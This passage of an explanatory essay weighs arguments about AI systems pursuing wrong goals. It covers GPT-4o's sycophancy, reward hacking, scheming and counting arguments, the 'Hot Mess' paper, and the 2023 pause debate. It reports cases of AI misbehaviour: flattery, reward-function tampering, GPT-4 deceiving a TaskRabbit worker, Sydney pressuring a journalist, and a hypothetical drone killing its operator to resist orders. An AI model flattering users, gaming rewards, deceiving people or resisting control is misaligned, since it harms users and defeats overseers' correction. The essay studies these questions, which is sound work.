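An invented example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose a user asks about a bad business idea. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 10% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Flattery wins once user feedback exceeds one third of the total, so training can favour it even while the main signal, which favours honesty, still has most of the weight. OpenAI didn't give its actual reward weights. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

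Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's automated tests looked good and a small trial group liked the update. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that people in the trial were also more likely to come back daily. The return rate had become an important measure inside the company.

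Withdrawing the update quickly also didn't fully fix the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. They report that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described that version as too sycophantic as well. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. We can't tell from these cases how many crises sycophancy caused, since some might have happened anyway.

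In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating, and outside researchers found it safer. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Whether people would correct the measures

People often notice a bad measure and change it. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of Lincoln Electric, which once paid typists a bonus per keystroke. The typists apparently responded by pressing the same key repeatedly during lunch, a problem any manager could see without a theory of proxies. Customers can complain or leave, and OpenAI's users forced a correction within days. Regulators can also investigate, and journalists can report problems that a company's own figures don't show.

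Carl Shulman, another researcher, made a stronger version of this objection in the comments on Christiano's post. If people had fairly well-behaved AI, he argued, they would use it to build better AI and to reverse most of the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose almost all control. He therefore doubted that a long, gradual decline was likely.

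Christiano and Kulveit's group reply that the people and institutions making the corrections face the same pressures. Companies can use their profits to lobby regulators and shape public opinion. Voters and officials may get their information from AI systems trained to hold their attention or win their approval. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano added that once people had delegated most work to billions of AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop them from taking it back.

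The last part of that reply weakens the claim that gradual harm doesn't require AI systems to resist correction. If the harm is permanent because AI workers refuse to give up their jobs, the argument depends on a collective form of premise 4. Kulveit and colleagues can avoid this, because in their account competition and dependence may be enough to stop people from reversing the change. But they then have to explain why voters and governments would keep tolerating an arrangement that was visibly hurting them.

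A quick, cheap correction does little to settle the disagreement, because Christiano also expects repairs to work at first. A better test is whether companies keep a correction that loses them users or revenue when their rivals don't make it. If OpenAI missed its target for daily users and still kept the less flattering behaviour, that would support the people who trust in repair. If companies repeatedly undid such corrections when usage fell, that would support the gradual view, especially if each new generation of systems took longer to correct than the last. Someone outside the companies would have to keep the record, using evidence such as hospital admissions or repeated audits like Milli's, because a company's own usage figures could be strong in both cases.

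## The case that trained AI systems are not optimisers of this kind

The classic argument and the gradual one both depend on AI systems optimising hard for their goals. Some psychologists, AI researchers and philosophers doubt that they will. Most of these sceptics accept that a relentless optimiser with the wrong goal would be dangerous, but they think training produces something less single-minded. Some of their reasons are much stronger than others.

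### Understanding a wish and caring about it

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker considers an AI system given the job of maintaining the water level behind a dam. It floods a town because nobody told it to care about the people living there. Pinker calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require engineers who are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but would give it control of the world without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire human brains but misunderstands a simple request. Pinker argues that weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence itself, not extras that an engineer might forget to install.

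He also objects to the idea that a clever machine would want power. Intelligence, he argues, is the ability to find new means to a goal, and having more of it doesn't supply any particular goal. People want to dominate rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped their brains. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, similarly argues that AI never had to evolve, so it lacks the survival instinct that would give it an impulse to dominate.

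Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown without any survival instinct, so Pinker's point about evolution is a good answer to films about vengeful robots but not to Omohundro's argument. Pinker's point also doesn't settle whether a real system would plan far enough ahead to resist shutdown.

The dam scenario raises a different issue, because a system can understand a wish without caring about it. The staff in the publication-count example knew that the university wanted good research, but they split their papers because the bonus depended on the count. A con artist may understand the victim's wishes better than the victim's friends do. Pinker's own view that being smart is not the same as wanting something supports this reply, because it implies that a smart system need not want what the speaker wants.

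His objection becomes stronger when developers train a system to serve people's intentions. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", a command on an old Symbolics computer. After an error, the user could type DWIM and the machine would try to work out what they had wanted, which succeeded surprisingly often. Chatbot developers aim for something similar when they train on human judgements, since an answer that takes a request absurdly literally will get a low score. Such a system is unlikely to flood a town through a misunderstanding. But the score still measures what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of answers that don't help them, as the flattering version of ChatGPT showed.

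Pinker also takes reassurance from engineers' testing of their products and from the fall in death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents, which are down more than 95% from their peaks. Those improvements came largely from studying past accidents, so they are reassuring about AI only if its early accidents are small enough to learn from. He also relied on the limits of AI in 2019, when systems handled narrow, well-defined problems. That argument is now weaker, because by the summer of 2025 researchers were testing models on multi-step repairs to real software.

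### What language models know about human values

Part of this exchange is now about what evidence language models provide. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4's abilities should change people's view of how hard the problem is. He was addressing researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares.

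In a passage that MIRI's Rob Bensinger quotes, Barnett says that MIRI had expected it to be hard to specify an explicit function that judges outcomes roughly as ordinary people do. Barnett thought that GPT-4 came close to being such a function. Someone can describe an outcome to it, ask how good the outcome is, and usually get a sensible answer. He was not making the broader claim that MIRI had thought AI would fail to understand human values, and in his post he asks readers not to come away with that idea.

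One disputed text is a story Yudkowsky published in 2007 about a device that makes a specified outcome happen. A user tries to get their mother out of a burning building by specifying that she end up far from its centre. The building explodes and throws her body clear. Nobody could list everything the user cared about, such as her being alive at the end. But a user who could have GPT-4 judge each possible rescue would not need a list, because GPT-4 would reject the explosion.

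Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that they had always expected a powerful AI to be good at predicting what people say, including about right and wrong. The device in the story is bad at language, but they said their argument did not depend on this. They said the hard part was getting a system to act on what it knows, which Yudkowsky treats as a problem of preference rather than prediction.

That is a fair defence of their record, but it does not refute Barnett's narrower claim. If GPT-4's answers are a usable function, developers can use them to score another system, which brings the training objective closer to the true goal. This would be real progress on misspecified objectives, but would do much less about learned goals.

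Barnett and his critics disagree about how accurate an AI's objective must be. He doubts that people need to capture human values in full detail to survive advanced AI. His critics answer that a function which agrees with people about ordinary outcomes may fail on the strange ones that a strong search turns up, so a stronger search requires a more accurate function. Barnett's position is stronger if the function's errors are all mild than if a few are severe, because a strong search looks for outcomes with severe errors.

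### What reward does to a system

Some versions of the classic argument assume that a system trained on reward will come to pursue reward as its goal and will seize control of whatever supplies it. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay on his site TurnTrout, that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such a "reward optimizer". He defines the term as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward.

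His reasoning starts from what reward does during training. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Those thoughts were about pizza and friends, so the person comes to care more about both. Similarly, suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active at the time, which recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but by then it has habits and preferences about rubbish. Pressing the button itself would turn it into a robot that cares about the button and leaves rubbish on the floor.

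One objection is that training keeps whatever gets the most reward, so it should favour systems that aim at reward. Turner replies that training favours aiming at anything that goes along with reward just as strongly. If a system is rewarded only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training selects equally for reaching red things. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he points to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, though most people don't treat that as their main aim.

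Textbook theorems also guarantee that certain learning algorithms will find the behaviour with the highest reward, but Turner points out that the theorems assume a lot, including that the learner tries every possible action. A learner that met their conditions would end up crossing the world to take a drug if the drug carried enough reward. Real learners don't try everything, and one that did would soon destroy itself.

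Yudkowsky and Soares find the comparison with evolution alarming because whatever goal a system gets instead of reward may be one that nobody chose. Turner's robot is harmless because its habits happen to be the ones its trainer wanted. His essay removes one route to disaster but leaves another open. In a note in the essay, Quintin Pope, another researcher, concedes part of the classic case when he remarks that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people changing its values in ways it would not endorse.

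In 2023 Turner narrowed the essay's claim to methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward, without the system using a model of the world to plan ahead. Critics say that this excludes many of the systems that matter, such as game-playing programs that search possible moves for the highest-scoring result. Turner suspects that the key factor is how much of a system's computation during use consists of such searching.

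He has also withdrawn his 2022 argument that a system early in training would have no more reason to think about reward than about the colour of the wall. He now accepts that language models have already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it.

In a later essay on TurnTrout, Turner maintains that the core claim still holds despite the many reports of reward hacking. He distinguishes pursuing the reward signal itself from "specification gaming", which means finding an unintended way to do well, such as writing a program that recites the expected test answers. He says nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But a system can pursue reward without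 altering its reward function, and Turner acknowledges that nobody has a reliable test for why a model acted as it did.

The distinction matters a great deal for predicting whether a system would try to take control of its own reward. It matters less to a customer who wanted working software and got a program that returns prewritten answers, because the proxy has failed whatever the system's motive was.

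### Counting the goals a system might have

If training doesn't produce a desire for reward, one way to predict which goals it does produce is to count the possible ones. The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general pattern: there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to AI, the argument is that only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligent system will probably have a goal that isn't.

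In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute a version of the counting argument that concerns scheming, where an AI system pretends to share people's aims while planning to gain power. The argument is that there are more ways to be a schemer, because a schemer could have almost any final goal, whereas a system that really shares people's aims could have only a few. Belrose and Pope reply that we can't infer anything from the number of possible goals unless training is about equally likely to arrive at each.

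Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using 1,000 labelled photographs and then sees ten new ones. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label the new photographs, all compatible with labelling the first 1,000 correctly. Only one is entirely right, so counting them and treating them as equally likely gives the network a one in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. Yet a network that is right 99% of the time on new photographs will get all ten right about 90% of the time. Simple counting gives the wrong estimate because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

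Belrose, who also argued against a pause, had already made a more general case for optimism with Pope. Their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* argues that developers have advantages over parents and governments because they can inspect and adjust every number in a model. In a memo posted on TurnTrout and inspired by a draft of the 2024 essay, Turner worried that activists in Washington were asking for policies based on unsound arguments of this sort.

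The criticism of bare counting is right, and some people who take scheming seriously accept it but disagree with the critics about what follows. Networks perform well on new photographs partly because researchers spent decades learning how to stop them from memorising the ones used in training. Nobody has comparable experience with learned goals. The worrying cases also involve circumstances unlike any in training, whereas the new photographs resemble the old ones.

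The worry about learned goals requires only one rival goal that earns the same score as the intended one and is at least as easy to learn, so it doesn't depend on counting possible goals either. The young researcher in the earlier example came to love praise because praise and good work always arrived together. Experiments can investigate which goals are easy to learn, and Belrose and Pope have good grounds for saying that listing possibilities can't settle the question. But refuting an argument that models will scheme is not evidence that they won't.

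### Whether mistakes point in one direction

A system with a wrong goal should make mistakes that serve that goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' mistakes have this kind of consistency. The researchers, two of whom were on a fellowship programme at Anthropic, gave each model the same task at least 30 times. If it makes the same mistake every time, its error is *bias*, which they compare to pursuing the wrong goal. If its mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, its error is *variance*. They use the formula

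error = bias² + variance

and define *incoherence* as variance divided by error. An incoherence of 0 means that the model fails in the same way each time, and an incoherence of 1 means that its failures have no consistent direction. For multiple-choice questions, they measure both parts with the KL divergence. Bias is the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer, and variance is the average distance between that average and the individual answers.

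The models, all current in the summer of 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 real software faults, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On one disconnection question, chosen because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched back and forth between two answers in almost every sample.

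Across all these tasks, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but substantially more incoherent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence slightly in most cases. Averaging several answers reduced it a lot, but averaging is of little use when an action can't be undone.

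The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they improved faster at pursuing the right target than at reaching it reliably.

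Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary of the work, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Critics object to the word "incoherence". RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a model with very little error can count as highly incoherent, while a rock, which always does the same thing, counts as perfectly coherent. On the software tasks, a model that passes a given test with probability *p* has error 1 − *p*, bias² (1 − *p*)² and variance *p*(1 − *p*). Its incoherence on that test, which is variance divided by error, is therefore *p*, so it rises as the model passes more often.

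| Chance of passing the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The model that nearly always does the job has the higher incoherence because its rare failures are less consistent, but it doesn't pursue the task any less steadily. A rise in incoherence with capability is therefore weak evidence against the classic argument, which is about how effectively a system pursues its goal overall.

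RobertM also thinks the paper emphasises the wrong results on model size. In most of the experiments, incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger. For Google's Gemma3 models, it fell on four of the five groups of questions. In a reply under the post, a member of the paper's team agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The team member suggested that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

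The finding about length is firmer, but it has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, short chains of plausible reasoning can lead to fewer of the possible answers than long chains can. The extra variety would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

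Even if a system's mistakes are scattered, it isn't necessarily safe. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the theory in 2023 and co-wrote the paper, suggested roughly calculating a system's effective capability by multiplying its total capability by the share it applies coherently. With invented numbers, a system with a capability of 100 that applies 20% coherently has an effective capability of 20. One with a capability of 1,000 that applies only 5% coherently has an effective capability of 50, so it could do more harm despite being much less coherent.

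The choice of tasks matters most for the argument about proxies. Each task had a clear right answer, so there was hardly any gap between what the researchers scored and what they wanted. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that where developers train on a badly chosen objective, the bias from that objective would come to dominate as models improve. Their results therefore count mainly against accidentally learned goals, and the researchers recommend more work on misspecified objectives and reward hacking.

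### Minds without a utility function

Several of these disputes rest on the philosophical question of whether "maximising a utility function" describes any mind well. Turner told AXRP in 2021 that maximising an objective seemed to him an unnatural way to get the properties people want from an AI system. A system that worked this way would consider every outcome it could bring about and choose the one it ranked highest.

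Omohundro's case for expecting this rests on a theorem that applies only to agents whose preferences meet certain conditions. One condition is that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Many people don't meet it. Suppose a woman has no preference between a career as a doctor and one as a musician. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra £500 a year for the doctor's job would make her prefer it. For most people in her position it wouldn't, so they neither prefer one career nor are exactly indifferent.

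Omohundro would say that such gaps cost her something. She might swap the better-paid doctor's job for music, and then music for the ordinary doctor's job, and end up £500 a year worse off. But she can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. She doesn't have to rank every life she could lead on a single scale to avoid waste, and an AI system needn't do so either.

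The theorem can also mislead because a utility function can be found to fit any behaviour. If a function assigns one to exactly what a dishwasher did and zero to everything else, the dishwasher has maximised its utility, but we can't infer from this whether it will resist being unplugged. To predict that a system will resist, we would have to show that it has fairly stable aims about the future and chooses its actions to achieve them.

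People aren't utility maximisers either, yet they have transformed the planet, often at the expense of other species, which weakens this objection. A comment under RobertM's post gives the example of people building next to an anthill. They have many loosely connected projects and no grand goal, but once they start building, the ants' preferences soon stop mattering. On this view, a system needs only some preferences about the world and much more ability than its neighbours to be dangerous. Other commenters note that AI companies are training models to keep working on one task for longer, which requires at least some of the steadiness that sceptics say is missing.

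The objection succeeds against arguments that require a perfect maximiser, such as those predicting that a system will push every variable its goal omits to an extreme. But capable systems that persistently pursue several imperfect goals could still be dangerous. They might also be easier to bargain with or correct, since no single goal would outweigh everything else.

### Where the predictions differ

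Turner predicts that nobody will publish a credible result in which ordinary reinforcement learning produces a system that chooses reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and that also tries to influence the reward signal itself. Deliberately training the system to seek reward wouldn't count. He thinks such a result is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may imitate stories about reward-seeking AI. He has therefore made a second prediction about whether the behaviour would still appear once researchers had ruled out imitation.

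A result of that kind would refute Turner, but failing to find one would not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because they expect learned goals to differ from reward. The other disagreements could be tested in different ways.

| What to watch | What the sceptics expect | What the classic view expects |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on long tasks as models improve | They stay scattered | They increasingly serve some consistent aim |
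| Situations unlike those in training | Trained behaviour mostly carries over | Unintended goals show up, especially when acting on them would succeed |
| Models' grasp of what people want | Compliance improves along with it | Compliance can lag behind, while the ability to look compliant improves |

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that they offer no theory that data could refute. This criticism has some merit. On the classic view, weak systems would cooperate whatever their goals, so their good behaviour is consistent with both sides' positions. The view's most distinctive prediction is about systems strong enough to win a conflict with humans, which nobody can safely test.

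The first row of the table is easier to test. Companies want models that can carry out projects lasting weeks, and researchers can give such models the same long project many times and compare the failures. They would need tasks where the score and the true goal differ, which *The Hot Mess of AI* mostly lacked. If models became reliable over weeks and their remaining failures were still as scattered as Sonnet 4's answers about being disconnected, it would be hard to argue that they had a hidden goal. If the failures kept tending towards the same unintended result, even after developers had tried to train it away, the sceptics' position would be equally hard to defend.

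## How the argument was used and disputed in the 2023 pause debate

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the argument about wrong goals became part of a public dispute over whether to stop building more powerful AI. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, prompted the dispute. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable way. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree to a pause quickly.

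During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would check that developers followed them. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking for large amounts of computing power, ways to mark AI-generated material, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general or withdraw existing products.

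The signatories included Russell, Omohundro, Soares, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

Accounts of when the letter appeared differ by a week. The letter is dated 22 March, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts its anniversaries from then. But Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, wrote on 30 March that it had come out the day before, and the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group critical of the letter, gives Tuesday 28 March. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted a copy to a forum at 04:04 on 29 March. The likeliest explanation is that people shared the letter on social media before its embargo ended, as FLI's *FAQs about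 FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) mentions. FLI seems to have collected signatures privately from about 22 March, and the public first saw the letter on the night of 28 to 29 March.

Mathews counted more than 1,200 signatures on 30 March, and the institute had 27,565 by 5 May. Some early signatures were false because pranksters had added other people's names.

### How far the letter relied on the argument

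The letter's main text contains almost nothing about proxies. It doesn't mention a reward, a training objective or a system that pursues the wrong goal. The closest it comes is the word "aligned", which names one of eight qualities that the institute wanted developers to improve. The letter asks whether we should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, and whether we should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of civilisation. The last two questions concern the outcome that the classic argument predicts, but the letter doesn't explain how it would come about.

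The institute cites research on wrong goals in a note supporting its claim that AI could pose profound risks. The note cites twelve works, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Russell's *Human Compatible*, Ngo's paper on deep learning, and a paper by Cohen and colleagues on advanced agents that interfere with their own reward. It also cites papers on jobs and on the social harms of language models.

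In the main text, the institute argues that companies are racing to build systems that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control", and that they should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be good. This puts the burden of proof on the developers. Someone could accept this argument without any view on Goodhart's law, just as a regulator can refuse to license a drug without knowing how it might hurt patients. The proxy argument is one reason to lack that confidence, and the possibility that criminals will misuse a system is another.

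The FAQ, published on 31 March, doesn't use the argument either. It mentions researchers who showed that a model for designing medicines could also design chemical weapons, which is misuse. It also mentions a person who died by suicide after a conversation with a chatbot. A bad proxy could have contributed to that death if the chatbot's makers had trained it to keep people talking, but the institute doesn't suggest this.

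The institute had the argument in mind. Its staff consulted Russell and Bengio while writing the letter, and in 2022 it had said that the danger of AI came from competence, not from malevolence or consciousness. The letter left out the mechanism, which probably made it easier to get signatures from people who would have disagreed about it.

For *Why They're Worried*, written for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the letter, got contributions from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Most signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi said that he "disagreed with almost every line". The signatories' worries included misinformation, emotional attachment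 to chatbots, lost jobs and concentrated power.

The sample was small, and nobody had peer-reviewed the paper. It is still good evidence that signing the letter did not necessarily mean supporting the proxy argument.

### Russell on goals that nobody chose

Russell explained the argument to general audiences without claiming that disaster was close. In a World Economic Forum podcast interview recorded in the weeks after the letter, he described two ways a language model could end up with a wrong goal.

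One problem with language models is that their objective is misspecified, because training rewards plausible words while people want words that do some good. Russell gives the example of a user who asked ChatGPT for documented cases of sexual harassment at universities. ChatGPT invented an incident, blamed a real person for it and cited newspaper articles that didn't exist. The citations were plausible because real articles are full of citations. Developers then try to correct the model with human feedback, which Russell compares to saying "bad dog" and hoping that the dog improves.

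The other is a learned goal. People write to win elections, arguments or lovers, so a model might imitate them best by acquiring similar goals. Russell calls this a reasonable assumption. His example is Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which kept urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife while Roose tried to get advice on buying a rake. Russell thinks the natural explanation is that something in the conversation activated a goal, but he accepts that there could be others. For instance, the model may have kept declaring its love simply because the conversation already contained several such declarations. In May, he told CNN (2023) that nobody knew whether language models had internal goals or what they might be.

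He also described GPT-4 as capable of deliberate deception, because it had told a TaskRabbit worker that it was visually impaired so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. The institute's FAQ says more cautiously that GPT-4 "could be prompted into" the trick. The difference matters for the argument about learned goals, because a system that deceives people when prompted to may have no goal of its own.

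Russell didn't think GPT-4 posed the danger described in the classic argument. Language models at the time seemed to be bad at long-term planning, and he was "not too concerned at the moment" that GPT-4 would go rogue in a way people couldn't manage. He thought misuse was much more feasible, since someone could have GPT-4 write a million personalised pieces of disinformation in a morning.

He wanted a pause so that regulation could catch up before anyone built AI that was more capable than people in every relevant way. Such AI would be more powerful than people, he argued, and nobody knew how to keep power over it forever. He compared developing it anyway to generating nuclear energy from uncontained explosions because nobody had worked out how to build a reactor.

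### Bengio's change of emphasis

Bengio gives the argument only a small part in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, his explanation of why he signed the pause letter. The main dangers he describes are political manipulation and the concentration of power. He points out that the letter does not claim GPT-4 will become autonomous, "which would be technically wrong". He treats AI systems that cause harm despite their programmers' objectives as a longer-term risk, worth studying but hard to predict.

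By May, Bengio had written an essay about that longer-term risk, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He assumes that brains are biological machines, so people could in principle build machines that learn as well as humans do. He argues that such machines would overtake humans because they could copy themselves, pool what the copies learned and read far more than any person. He concludes that someone could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals, and that it could be catastrophic if those goals did not guarantee human wellbeing. For example, if people asked it to fix climate change, it might design a virus that kills much of humanity, because humans are the main obstacle and the instructions weren't clear enough about what counts as harm.

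The essay's most detailed example of a proxy is company profit. Bengio says profit is a reasonably good proxy for useful goods and services, but more powerful companies find more legal loopholes and can lobby to change the law in their favour. He compares this lobbying to *wireheading*, named after experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its brain's pleasure centres and eventually dies because it has stopped eating.

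The comparison between AI systems and companies explains how a small mismatch between proxy and true goal can do more damage as the optimiser becomes more powerful. It gives less support to the idea that the damage would be permanent, because governments eventually passed laws against both of Bengio's examples, monopolies and pollution. Bengio answers that AI systems could be smarter than the largest companies and could act without human staff. The absence of staff would remove an important check, since employees sometimes refuse to do harmful things or report them to the authorities.

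Bengio also considered a catastrophe that doesn't depend on a proxy goal, in which someone deliberately tells a powerful AI system to kill people. He thought this was the simplest scenario to understand. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* proposes a poll that breaks the danger into separate statements. The first is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman system that a midsize company can afford. The next is that somebody will intentionally give such a system a catastrophic task. A perfectly obedient system would make that scenario worse, so solving the problem of wrong goals would not be enough to prevent it.

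In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that recent progress had led him and his fellow Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, to revise their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad competence (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). But the three disagreed about what to do, and LeCun became one of the best-known opponents of a pause.

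### Yudkowsky's case for a permanent ban

Yudkowsky made the classic argument to the public in an article that TIME published on 29 March. He wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He argued that the danger comes from powerful systems that "optimize hard", and that such a system would use people's atoms for something else unless someone had made it care about people.

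Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on computing power that would fall as training methods became more efficient. He also thought governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. After some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, he explained that he meant conventional strikes, even if the data centre's owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He did not expect governments to adopt the policy.

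The article leaves out most of the reasoning behind its conclusion. It says people don't know how to make an AI system care about them, and many of its critics would agree. But it doesn't explain why training would produce a system that optimises hard, which is the premise the sceptics reject.

### The drone that never attacked its operator

A widely reported illustration of the argument came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force, who later said it was a thought experiment. At a conference in London in May 2023, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, when the operator forbade some of the strikes, the drone killed the operator. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give orders. After the story had spread around the world, Hamilton said that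 he had misspoken, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation.

The story is still a clear example of a misspecified objective. Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. Obeying earns 70 points and killing the operator earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator makes obeying the better choice of the two, but the drone can still earn 100 by destroying the tower, which carries no penalty. A better rule would award points only for strikes the operator has approved. Killing the operator would then earn nothing, because he could no longer approve strikes, though the drone could still gain by faking his approval.

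Hamilton's version assumes that the drone knows where its orders come from and can work out how to stop them. A drone that could only choose between missile sites could not attack a tower. The thought experiment shows what the score would reward, but experiments would be needed to show whether a trained system would find that plan.

### Present harms and the people responsible for them

Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers whom the letter cited. The first work in its notes is the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. According to Fortune (2023), Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said on Twitter that the letter was feeding the hype about AI. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* describes objections from four researchers whose work the letter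 cited.

In a reply published by the DAIR Institute, the "Stochastic Parrots" authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking AI-generated media, but said that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar case. They argued that the letter focused on deliberate disinformation when people's reliance on inaccurate tools was a more pressing problem, and on machines taking every job when companies were already using AI to exploit workers.

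Part of this criticism is that politicians and journalists have limited attention, and talk of extinction may divert some of it from people whom AI is already harming. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns were not mutually exclusive and that it had supported laws against present harms. The letter's demands partly support this reply, since liability and independent audits would help with discrimination and fraud as well as with loss of control. But demands that address both concerns don't guarantee them equal attention, and most of the publicity was about the pause and the more dramatic risks.

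The critics also objected to treating AI as something that causes harm by itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation* (Malik, 2023) argued that we should worry about the people who control AI. When industry leaders issued another warning in May, Goudarzi (2023) asked why they kept releasing and improving a technology they gravely feared. She pointed out that AI, unlike a tsunami, has makers who could slow it down.

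This objection shows that the usual way of talking about proxies leaves out whose goal the proxy stands for. Time spent on a website is a poor proxy for what its users want, but it may be an excellent one for the advertising revenue the company wants, in which case the company sees no failure. Better methods of giving AI systems the intended goal would then help the company pursue revenue more accurately, which might leave users worse off. The remedy would have to come from regulation, competition or the company's staff.

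Bengio's account of profit as a proxy is close to the same point, so the two sides had more in common than the tone of the debate suggested. However, the objection doesn't refute the classic argument, because a company that permanently lost control of its AI system would not be getting what it wanted either.

### LeCun, Ng and the Munk Debate

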